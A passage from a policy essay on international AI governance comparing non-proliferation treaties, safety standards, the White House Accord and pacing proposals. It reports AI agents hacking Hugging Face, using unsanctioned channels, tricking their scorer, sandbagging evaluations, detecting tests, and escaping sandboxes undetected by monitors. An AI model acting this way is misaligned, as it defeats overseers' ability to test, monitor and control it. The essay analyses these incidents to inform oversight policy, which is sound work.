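Enforcement could itself lead to war. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, even though Iraq was a party to the NPT. A data centre is easier to attack than a buried enrichment plant, and an attacker might expect a lower risk of escalation.

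If fewer groups built advanced AI, fewer people could also use it to seize power, and courts, journalists and foreign governments could watch them more closely. But those few would face less competition, and the treaty would confirm their position. The excluded countries would give up more than non-nuclear states did under the NPT. Germany and Japan grew rich without nuclear weapons, but a country without its own strong AI might depend on foreign companies for much of its industry and research, and perhaps for its government's paperwork.

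Control could also tighten inside the permitted countries. Toner writes that some members of the AI safety coalition have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to technological risks, and she urges advocates who don't want that to say so. Non-proliferation seems more likely to concentrate power than to disperse it, unless the excluded countries gain some say over the permitted ones.

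### A defence in three steps

Someone who accepts all of this could still support the agreement as a stage on the way to a better one. The argument has three steps:

1. Fewer builders are easier to coordinate. If only a handful of companies in one or two countries can train the strongest models, a later agreement on safety needs the consent of very few people.
2. A secure lead gives the builders room to slow down. Developers who know that nobody can overtake them can afford months of testing and repair.
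3. Inspection habits built for one purpose serve another. Officials who already track chips to prevent smuggling can use the same records to check a limit on training.

The nuclear record lends some support to the claim about coordination. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when they held nearly all the world's nuclear weapons. China has since refused to join talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

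A non-proliferation agreement on AI would remove few competitors today, because few other countries are about to build a frontier model, so it would hardly change who has to negotiate. Its value would come later, when falling costs bring more countries within reach of dangerous systems. Toner doubts that chip controls can stop terrorists but thinks they could help limit this spread to more countries.

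Having few developers also does not guarantee that they will cooperate. The leading American companies share a government, courts and much of a labour market, yet they have no binding agreement on how fast to develop AI. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult and would need government support. A treaty could provide that support, but so could an American law, without excluding anyone from building advanced AI.

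### Would a secure lead be used to slow down?

The argument from a secure lead conflicts with the argument from coordination. Coordination among a few builders requires a treaty that includes China, but if both countries are permitted holders, American companies have no secure lead over China. China will not sign a treaty that holds it back. American chip controls already hold China back without a treaty. Toner told Wiblin that one reason these controls have no clear goal is that hostility to China was one of the few things Washington could agree on, so a policy that hurt China could win support without anyone deciding what it was for. A government that hasn't settled why it wants a lead may not choose to use it for safety work.

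The lead would also have to be long enough. Suppose the leaders are seven months ahead and their rivals keep going at full speed. If the leaders stop completely, the rivals catch up after seven months. If the leaders continue at half speed, the lead lasts fourteen months, but they make seven months' worth of progress. Either way, they gain seven extra months for safety work. The extra time can't exceed the length of the lead unless the rivals slow down too.

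Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A seven-month lead is too short for that. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could no longer follow American laboratories so closely, which is just enough to reach the lower end of Amodei's range. So tighter controls on chips and weights might turn a token pause into a useful one. MIRI's researchers expect the safety problems to take perhaps decades to solve, so they would consider neither lead long enough.

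Even with a long lead, whoever held it would have to choose to slow down, though there are better reasons to expect this than there were a year ago. In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He now argues for pacing, with support from several rivals. Platformer reports that METR's findings set off a debate about whether lawmakers should hurry to build mechanisms for pacing.

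The evidence on the other side is more direct. American companies already had a lead of half a year or more in the summer of 2026, yet by Amodei's account AI advanced drastically faster from roughly that summer, as models did more of the work of building their successors. The pressure on these companies came from domestic competitors. An American company that is seven months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American company, and a treaty that keeps foreigners out would not change that. Trump promised the UN that his government would only encourage superintelligence, which does not suggest that Washington would make all of these companies slow down.

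The first nuclear lead is a discouraging precedent. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. In 1946 it offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled the dangerous parts of nuclear technology, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and the talks failed. Between 1945 and 1949 the American arsenal grew from a handful of weapons to well over a hundred. President Truman responded to the Soviet test by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb. The United States had been willing to restrain itself only if it kept its lead until international control was in place, and the Soviet Union could not accept that.

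### What the disarmament promise achieved

The holders of advanced AI could promise in advance to use their lead responsibly, as the nuclear states promised in Article VI of the NPT to negotiate towards disarmament. The world's nuclear stockpile still grew for about sixteen years after the treaty took effect, to roughly 70,000 warheads in 1986, but it has since fallen by more than four-fifths.

Article VI probably deserves only a small part of the credit for this. The deepest cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow in the late 1980s and early 1990s, as the Cold War ended and both governments wanted to save money and reduce the danger of war. The treaty gave other countries an argument for disarmament and regular occasions to make it, but no way to compel the nuclear states to disarm. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that those states must conclude disarmament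 negotiations as well as hold them, but they did not. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

A promise by AI developers to slow down once their lead was secure would be even weaker if it had no date. The nuclear states could take sixteen years to begin cutting their arsenals because their weapons did not improve themselves. If AI systems continue to take over the work of building their successors, a delay of even two years might be too long for the developers' promise to matter.

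### Would the inspections carry over?

The NPT does not oblige the nuclear states to accept inspection. They voluntarily let the IAEA into some of their civilian sites but kept it out of their weapons programmes. The NPT created a large body of skilled inspectors, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not use the agency when they agreed to cut their missiles. They relied on their own satellites and, from 1988, on inspectors whom each side sent to the other's bases.

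The equipment for AI non-proliferation could at least be reused for other agreements. Toner is pessimistic about using the location checks and connection limits built into chips to stop terrorists, but she thinks the same features could help verify an agreement between the United States and China, after much more technical work. A register of large clusters would also help anyone who later wanted to cap training. The United States and China would have to put their own clusters on it from the start, whereas the NPT made no equivalent demand of the nuclear-weapon states.

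Chip records would reveal very little about loss of control, however. An inspector visiting OpenAI in July 2026 could have confirmed that every chip was in place while the agents were organising their attack. To find out what had happened, Wijk and colleagues needed some 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI invited them to work there for six days, agreed the scope of their work, and could remove non-public information from their report. They praised its cooperation, but a less forthcoming company could have refused to let them in.

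Inspectors also cannot take a model's reasoning at face value. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic admitted one of its automated monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's faulty justifications made the attack look legitimate. Anthropic also said that its internal systems as a whole would have flagged the behaviour immediately. An outside inspector would want to test that claim, but experience counting chips would not prepare them to do so.

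### What an agreement would need to cover loss of control

Negotiators would have to put duties on the permitted developers themselves, starting before release. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model no customer could use. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that its agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May. A rule that covered only products on sale would not have applied to that model or to the agents' conduct during training.

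METR's staff were invited to investigate, but under an agreement independent investigators would need a right to see transcripts, run their own tests and report their findings to the other parties. Developers would have to report serious incidents within days, even if nobody was harmed. Because models from several companies behaved badly in similar tests, the parties would need results from all of those companies, not just the one with the latest accident.

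The parties would also have to agree in advance what happens when a model fails a test. If only the company that built the model has to stop, its competitors gain, so every company has a reason to design easy tests or explain away the results. A rule that slowed all the permitted developers would weaken that incentive. It would have to cover the use of AI to build more capable AI, because otherwise a company could keep a dangerous model off the market and still use it to develop the next one.

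Finally, the holders' version of Article VI would need deadlines and a body independent of the holders to judge whether they had met them. Countries that had agreed not to build advanced AI could reasonably ask for seats on that body, since an accident in California or Hangzhou could affect them as much as anyone.

With these additions, most of the protection against loss of control would come from the rules on the permitted developers. Limiting who may build advanced AI would still help, because it would stop a newcomer from overtaking the permitted developers while they slowed down. Without that limit, a government asked to hold back its own companies could answer that someone else would go ahead.

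## What would international safety standards require, and would they be enough?

Safety standards impose duties on developers, and governments could apply them without first deciding which countries may have advanced AI. A company could keep building more capable models as long as it met the requirements.

Governments have not agreed on an international safety standard for frontier models, but two proposals suggest what one might contain. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) outlines a worldwide licensing system. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes rules for the United States. These would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and only companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The financial test spares start-ups the paperwork, but it would also exempt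 a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

### What regulators could ask of a developer

Oversight could begin before training. Trager and colleagues suggest a licence for each model trained with more than roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would tell its national regulator how it planned to train the model, on what data and on which machines, and the regulator could check that the run took place on those machines. Data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would need their own licence, which they could lose by renting computing power to an unlicensed developer. A company that ignored the rules would therefore have trouble finding enough chips.

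Testers would then look for dangerous capabilities in the model, such as hacking, deception, long-term planning or the ability to do AI research. There is no common benchmark yet, as Miailhe points out in The Korea Times, and a standard would supply one. Interpreting the results is harder. Righetti has warned against reading too much into a model's answers to biology questions. According to Scholefield and colleagues, he suggests deciding what evidence would convince a sceptical politician, then designing a test that could produce it. His example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. If volunteers with the model got much further than those without it, few people would dispute that the model was dangerous.

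Regulators would also want evidence about alignment, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Testers usually give the model a simulated job that offers a chance to cheat or escape its confines, run the job many times, and count how often the model takes the chance. They also read the reasoning the model writes out as it works. The EU already asks for some of this evidence. Under its code of practice for general-purpose models, developers report to the European Commission's AI Office on how well people can monitor their systems, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

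For security, Anthropic proposes that developers protect their whole development environment against employees as well as outside hackers, regularly test their defences by attacking them, and tell a government agency when somebody tries to distil their models. Trager and colleagues would also have regulators require developers to take measures against unauthorised copying of model weights and against forbidden kinds of further training. A company that publishes its weights can't prevent either, so this requirement would be among the hardest to negotiate with China.

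Safety standards can easily overlook models that developers use internally. Anthropic lists automated AI research among the four dangers that its proposed rules should address, but the new power it wants governments to have is to block or deter deployment, which would not cover a model used in a developer's own laboratory. A stricter standard would require a developer to meet certain conditions before letting a model do AI research, such as keeping full logs and being able to stop the work at any moment.

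Regulators would also need rules for the tests themselves. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that every incident that companies and AISI had disclosed by early August 2026 happened during tests of hacking ability. In some of them, Irregular, a company that OpenAI and Anthropic had hired to test their models, had mistakenly given the models internet access. The people responsible took at least several days to notice what the models had done, and sometimes weeks or months. A rule that a company must report an incident within three days achieves little if the company takes three months to notice it, so the rule would also have to require monitoring.

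Release conditions would set how strong a model's safeguards must be before the public can use it. They could not require unbreakable safeguards, because AISI has found a way around those of every system it has tested. But some safeguards take much longer to break than others. AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets around a model's rules on almost any topic, and for a later generation of models they needed several hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls that a roughly 40-fold improvement. A standard could set a minimum number of hours that safeguards must withstand expert attack, as some standards for safes do, although several hours is not long for a group that has spent years planning an atrocity.

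Finally, outsiders would check the company's work. Anthropic proposes that each developer engage at least one qualified evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. It also proposes that governments set standards for evaluators. If the company chooses and pays its evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient, a familiar problem in financial auditing. Some people would place evaluators permanently inside the companies.

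### Certifying countries instead of companies

A national rule reaches only companies that the country can regulate. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to write the international standards into its own law and show the organization that its regulator could enforce them on companies.

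Trade rules would enforce certification. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with the help of an uncertified country's AI, and would refuse to export advanced chips and similar inputs to uncertified countries. Aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes the safety standards, and American officials can bar a country's airlines from the United States if they find that the country does not meet those standards.

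The organisation could make these trade rules a condition of the certificate. Most international agreements are hard to enforce because punishing a violator also harms the country that does it, and every country hopes that another will go first. Under this rule, a country that kept trading with a violator would risk losing its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcing the agreement only by acting together. But if one very large market left the system, others might follow, and the agreement could revert to a weaker form or collapse.

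Certifying countries also protects secrets. An inspector who understood a frontier model well enough to judge its safety would learn a lot about how to build one, and some scholars think that states used the IAEA to pick up nuclear knowledge in this way. Under the certification plan, the United States and China would each inspect their own companies, while small countries without their own experts could ask the organisation to inspect theirs. The drawback is that people outside China could judge how strictly the Chinese regulator did its job only by the results.

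The import rule would be hard to apply to software. A customs officer can turn back a plane, but cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a gearbox. Trager and colleagues concede that export controls would have to adapt to software. The plan also covers only civilian AI, which they define as everything except AI built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as defence and intelligence. They expect the serious dangers to appear first in private companies, which was reasonable in 2023 and still seems true. But if a government took over its leading laboratory for military reasons, the plan would no longer cover that laboratory.

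### A standards body without a treaty

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. Trager (2026) sees little hope for now that the United States and China will sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI. He instead proposes a body that would write standards and list the countries that don't meet them, and he thinks governments could set it up within months.

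His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, not a treaty. It assesses whether each country's laws and regulators stop financial crime, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fail on a "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a "black list". Members must then make their banks check any business with a blacklisted country more closely. A bank that gets this wrong risks fines in the billions and losing the relationships it needs to handle dollars, so many banks stop dealing with listed countries. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards.

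An AI body on this pattern could ask its members to ban the development of models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and to make companies accept monitoring and safety tests by third parties. Trager also suggests letting companies pursue recursive self-improvement only under strict supervision and only if people could stop it. This rule goes further than Anthropic's proposal because it would apply to what a company does with a model before release.

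Laws are public, so anyone could check whether a country had adopted the standards, for example whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. To check whether companies obey, Trager proposes collecting data from the firms that sell computing power to developers and having the leading developers share information directly. Members could refuse to supply a listed country. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, Germany optical equipment and South Korea memory chips.

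The comparison with banking is weakest for the United States, the case that matters most. Blacklisting hurts a small country because it depends on the dollar system far more than the system depends on it. A body that listed the United States would be asking its members to give up access to most of the world's AI computing power and all of the best models. Trager expects Washington and Beijing to join, especially if their trading partners do. The suppliers he names have leverage, but so far they have mostly used it at America's request, and using it against America would be a very different decision.

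### What the middle powers could do with their markets

Countries without frontier developers could set conditions on their own. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for the EU and countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa to open their combined markets only to companies whose models have passed mandatory pre-release tests and independent audits. These governments would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and agree on a common agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

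Standards have spread across borders before, in privacy law. After the EU adopted its data protection regulation in 2016, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook changed their policies to keep their European customers. A company that has built one compliant product often finds it easier to sell it everywhere. Trager and colleagues also cite the regulation's influence on law in at least 120 countries.

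AI companies may be harder to pressure. *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China*, in The Economist, reports that Demis Hassabis expects the rest of the world to sign up to whatever system America adopts. It also quotes Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, on what would happen to countries that lost access to American models and data centres: "Are your factories going to still run?" Access to a market is good leverage only if the seller needs the market more than the buyer needs the product, and the balance shifts towards the seller as factories and hospitals rely more on AI. The June order against Anthropic had already shown customers that their access could be cut off.

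Even if the middle powers stayed united, market access conditions would have another limit, because they apply only to products. A company could train a model, use it for research and sell it at home while delaying its sale in Europe or India for a year, or never selling it there. Market conditions therefore work better against misuse by customers than against an accident inside the laboratory.

### The White House Accord

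The companies have made their own promises in the meantime. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's new term for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits, and on 3 December they agreed on dates with the White House, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

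| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for misalignment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
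| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Aim to hold a review meeting by 31 January 2027 |

This is better than a promise about finished products because the controls cover training too. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write common standards. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the text allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

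The Accord creates no legal duties, however. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Each auditor will check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, not whether they are good enough, so a firm whose weak controls work as intended could pass. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter accreditation, but nobody has publicly answered her question.

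An internal team is only useful if managers listen to it. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as the solution. No Chinese company signed, and the companies that did sign did not say what they would do if a model failed.

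### What current tests can't show

Any standard, voluntary or not, is only as good as the tests behind it. AISI, which probably has more experience testing frontier models than any other government body, has said that evaluations can't currently act as a "certification" that a system is safe. Part of the reason, according to Scholefield and colleagues, is that small changes to the wording of a prompt can change the result, and testers can't foresee every situation in which a model might do harm.

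Both problems get worse when a model is more capable than the people testing it. Testers can confirm that a model refuses the dangerous requests they think of. If the model is more expert in computer networks than they are, they may neither think to look for its most harmful plan nor recognise it. No accepted test shows that a system more capable than its testers is safe.

Tests can miss rare failures even in weaker models. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one task out of every 10,000. A tester who ran 300 trials would have a 97% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 trials without a single failure. If the model carried out a million tasks a day, it would fail this way about a hundred times a day.

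That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as at work, which is no longer a safe assumption. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated when they were real. A model that can guess when a situation is artificial could also behave well only during tests. OpenAI acknowledges in GPT-6 Astra's system card, the safety document released with the model, that it deliberately did badly in evaluations without being caught when researchers pushed it to. OpenAI did not report that the model does this unprompted. Tests can also overstate a model's abilities if it cheats, UK AISI warns, so its staff read the transcripts by hand before publishing a result.

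Reading a model's written reasoning has been one of the best ways to catch such behaviour, but it is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) describes several changes that the institute found while testing models before release. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), AISI found that earlier models could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes without writing down any working, while GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take the student about 40 minutes. A model that can reason that much without writing it down can also do some planning without leaving a record.

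Researchers also told models to leave particular things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

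The 45% comes from AISI's tests of a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and it excludes the runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of the total. If the model refused at that rate in the weakest sandbox too, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI concludes that monitors are still worth having, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the post, that some of the changes came faster than they had expected.

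OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors did, that this was not deliberate, and that the model does not do its thinking in a hidden layer. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety non-profit Nightingale, told Axios (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026) that the loss of insight was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". OpenAI has responded by monitoring everything Astra does with tools for outside customers, which takes significant computing power. A standard could require every developer to do the same, and could forbid the release of any model that is harder to monitor than a fixed level. Companies would then no longer gain a competitive advantage by accepting a less transparent model in exchange for better performance.

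International safety standards would not solve the whole problem. They get their information from audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts in companies, governments and universities, and warned that all three may become harder.

### Would negotiators settle for too little?

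Standards that many governments write together tend to reflect what the least willing of them will accept. Trager and colleagues call theirs minimum standards for this reason, and would let any country set stricter rules at home. They also warn that companies might capture the body that writes the standards, and that disputes among the great powers could leave it unable to decide anything. The IAEA was easier to run because the five permanent members of the UN Security Council all wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but they have no equally strong common interest in regulating AI. The least willing government may well be the American one, which has just told its companies to regulate themselves.

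Supporters reasonably reply that a weak standard can be strengthened. The FATF, for example, issued new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. A compute cap must be lowered constantly to keep up with better algorithms, but a rule that a model must pass a certain hacking test before release stays just as strict however little compute the model took to train. The compute threshold for taking the test would still need revision. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, in two years a company could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model from today with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the threshold Anthropic proposes.

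Standards would also bind the leading AI companies from the start, because a duty to test and report would fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before anyone else. The NPT, by contrast, required only a vague promise to disarm from the nuclear powers, with no deadline. Standards would ease some of the competitive pressure on the leading companies, since their rivals would have to do the same work.

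But how fast standards tighten depends on what prompts governments to act. The new rules of 2001 followed attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people. The incidents of July 2026 killed nobody, and two months later they had led to an accord with no legal force. If rules become strict only after an AI failure as shocking as those attacks, a system that relies on tightening them later may be too slow for the dangers that worry safety researchers most.

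### When a standard amounts to a halt

Governments could avoid weak minimum standards by deciding what they would need to know and refusing to compromise on it. Miotti and Wasil want the developer to produce "affirmative evidence of safety", so that the regulator does not have to prove danger. Cass-Beggs and others propose a ban above an "unacceptable" level of risk, based on the same idea.

Nobody currently has such evidence for a system more capable than its testers. A rule that required it before training would stop every developer at the same point, which would in effect be a halt. Unlike under MIRI's treaty, the first company to produce the evidence could go ahead without waiting for diplomats to raise a cap. Companies would then have equally strong reasons to fund safety research and to present weak evidence as conclusive.

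The effect of a safety standard depends heavily on when it applies. If a developer needed the evidence only before release, as under Anthropic's proposal, a strict standard would make customers safer by halting sales of the new model, but training and internal use would continue.

Governments may also drop a standard that is impossible to meet. The EU's AI Act was due to impose strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026. The technical standards and tools that companies needed to show compliance were not ready in time, and *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (Haggard and McKinney, 2026) reports that the EU postponed the duties to December 2027. Companies did not have to take any products off the market in the meantime.

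Negotiators would therefore have to decide what happens while the tests don't exist. If developers may not proceed without the evidence, none of them could meet the standard and all would have to stop. The EU took the opposite approach, under which a duty begins only when regulators can check it. The same standard would then have no effect on the most advanced systems until the science of testing caught up with them.

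## Could an agreement slow development, or stop it only when danger signs appear?

Governments that won't accept a halt but doubt that safety standards would catch the worst dangers in time could agree on something in between. Under a conditional treaty, development continues until a stated danger sign triggers a stop, so negotiators have to agree on what counts as a danger sign. Under a pacing agreement, states slow development from the start, even if nothing has gone wrong, so negotiators have to agree on how to measure its speed.

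### A treaty that can stop a model

After reviewing other proposals, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty that would require close oversight of any model above a compute threshold. They leave the figure to national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models. The institutes would also decide how to count compute, which matters because a threshold based on pre-training alone would miss the compute used in post-training. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would not exempt a joint international laboratory.

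Public officials would test each model at intervals while the company was building it, with access to its internal workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms could check the company's security and whether its managers take safety seriously. The officials could also demand a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays below a set level. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year, but no accepted method can produce a comparable figure for a frontier model.

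If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk from misuse, loss of control or another malfunction, member states would have to ensure that its development paused. Scholefield and colleagues also write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose such a risk. These tests differ, and in many hard cases the institutes would neither have found an unacceptable risk nor be convinced that there was none. For example, a model might pass every evaluation while the testers suspect that it detected that it was being tested. If their doubt is enough to pause development, the treaty comes close to a halt, as a strict safety standard would. If it isn't, the company can continue development while experts debate the risk.

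The institutes might disagree with one another too. Each may get full access only to models built in its own country, so they would have to accept one another's results. China has no official institute, although researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that together do similar work. The US would have to trust a Chinese finding about DeepSeek, and China an American finding about OpenAI, even though either country could lose its best model by reporting honestly. Scholefield and colleagues don't say how such a dispute would be settled.

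The pause would apply only to the model that failed. Competitors could keep training their own, so a company that reported a problem early would fall behind. Under Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's "coordinated pausing", one of the schemes in the review, other developers would pause related work as well. Nobody would then benefit from a rival's bad result, but one careless company could hold up the whole industry.

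### Agreeing on when to brake

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, used to chair the risk group of the FATF, the anti-money-laundering body that Trager takes as his model. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) advises the two governments to negotiate when to slow or stop AI development rather than how fast it should go. They disagree about privacy, censorship and military AI, and will continue to. But neither gains if a system escapes control or helps someone start an epidemic, so she would limit the pact to catastrophes of that kind.

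Her warning signs are mostly trends, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and rapid progress towards dangerous biological or hacking skills. She would also count an unusual jump in a developer's use of chips, and methods that make it much harder for people to see what a system is doing. When the agreed signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards, certain development steps would slow or stop before anyone reached it. Wagman does not expect perfect verification. She wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and to have serious enough consequences, that both governments prefer to comply.

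By her list, a slowdown might already be due. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* reports that an internal Anthropic review in September 2026 found Claude could lead about 26% of the company's research and development tasks, up from zero in February, while people only supervised and gave general directions. OpenAI's agents spent part of July looking for ways to trick their scorer, and AISI has since found that new models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A pact signed today with these triggers could slow development immediately. Some advocates would be pleased, but a government attracted by a treaty that imposes no burden until later would ask for triggers that are harder to meet.

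Even with clear figures, the parties could dispute whether safeguards were keeping up. The figures could also be skewed. Anthropic had a version of Claude grade the research tasks, using a scheme from an outside company, and then had people check the results. That is a reasonable way to inform the public, but if a high score could stop the company's work, its staff would have a reason to interpret "lead" narrowly.

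### Would the brakes come on in time?

A trigger for halting development has to leave time to react. Claude's share rose by almost four percentage points a month between February and September. If a treaty had set the limit at 20% and officials had needed four months to confirm that a company had crossed it, the share would have reached about 35% at that rate before anybody stopped. A sudden advance would leave even less time, and a model that hides its abilities during tests might give no warning.

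Negotiators could respond by setting the triggers low and making the first pause automatic, with an investigation afterward. This would cause false alarms, which would be tolerable if the pauses were short and applied to every leading developer. But a company that lost a month because of a competitor's faulty measurement would lobby hard to raise the triggers.

Disputes over what an event means may be harder to avoid. Amodei treats the attack on Hugging Face as a warning for the whole industry, but admits that it is easy to dismiss as one company's failure, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small. OpenAI could add that it had given many of the agents impossible tasks by mistake. A narrow trigger, such as any AI agent breaking into an outside computer without permission, would leave less room for such disputes than a vague one like "loss of control". The incidents of July 2026 would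 have met the narrow trigger, but it would miss a system that did its damage inside the company.

### Amodei's three steps

Advocates of pacing want to be able to slow development before danger signs appear. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. Governments could then choose whether to use that capacity. Two months later Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had thought a slowdown basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September the growing role of AI in building AI, together with the attack on Hugging Face, had changed his mind.

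Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each company would first give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees, so that others could check its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. He expects progress would still seem fast.

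For the last step he offers a graded list of possible agreements, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out:

1. A ban on using AI to help make biological weapons.
2. Tests of powerful models before release, covering hacking, biology and alignment.
3. A mutually agreed speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
4. A full pause, which Amodei thinks unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

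The items on Amodei's list that governments could accept most easily would slow AI least, so negotiators could complete half the list without changing the pace of AI research. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would not deprive either country of anything it openly wants, and companies could comply by adding filters to models they already planned to build. Testing would delay releases by weeks, but companies could still use untested models in their own laboratories. Only the speed limit would directly restrain the development that worries Amodei most.

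### The November principles

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned from diplomacy to American law and set out five principles for it. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Evaluators inside the companies would be compulsory. A speed limit would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. The last principle, pacing the frontier, would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

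Under Amodei's proposal, government could block internal training and use as well as commercial release. Anthropic's earlier policy proposal covered only deployment. The change also brings Amodei close to Scholefield and colleagues, since a company would have to stop if its safeguards had not kept pace with its model's abilities.

Amodei suggests a waiting period as the speed limit. Companies could not use a new model with significantly greater capabilities to help improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Companies could still sell the model during the wait, so the public might use it before the companies' own AI researchers did.

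Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also put off pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

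### What a speed limit could measure

Speed limits for cars work because everyone measures speed the same way. The pace of AI development has no such standard measure, so a regulator would have to choose a proxy. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, compares the main candidates, and the table draws on it. The group, which makes forecasts and favours a much slower approach to superintelligence, offers the paper as a set of tentative proposals for American regulation that it thinks could also suit an international agreement.

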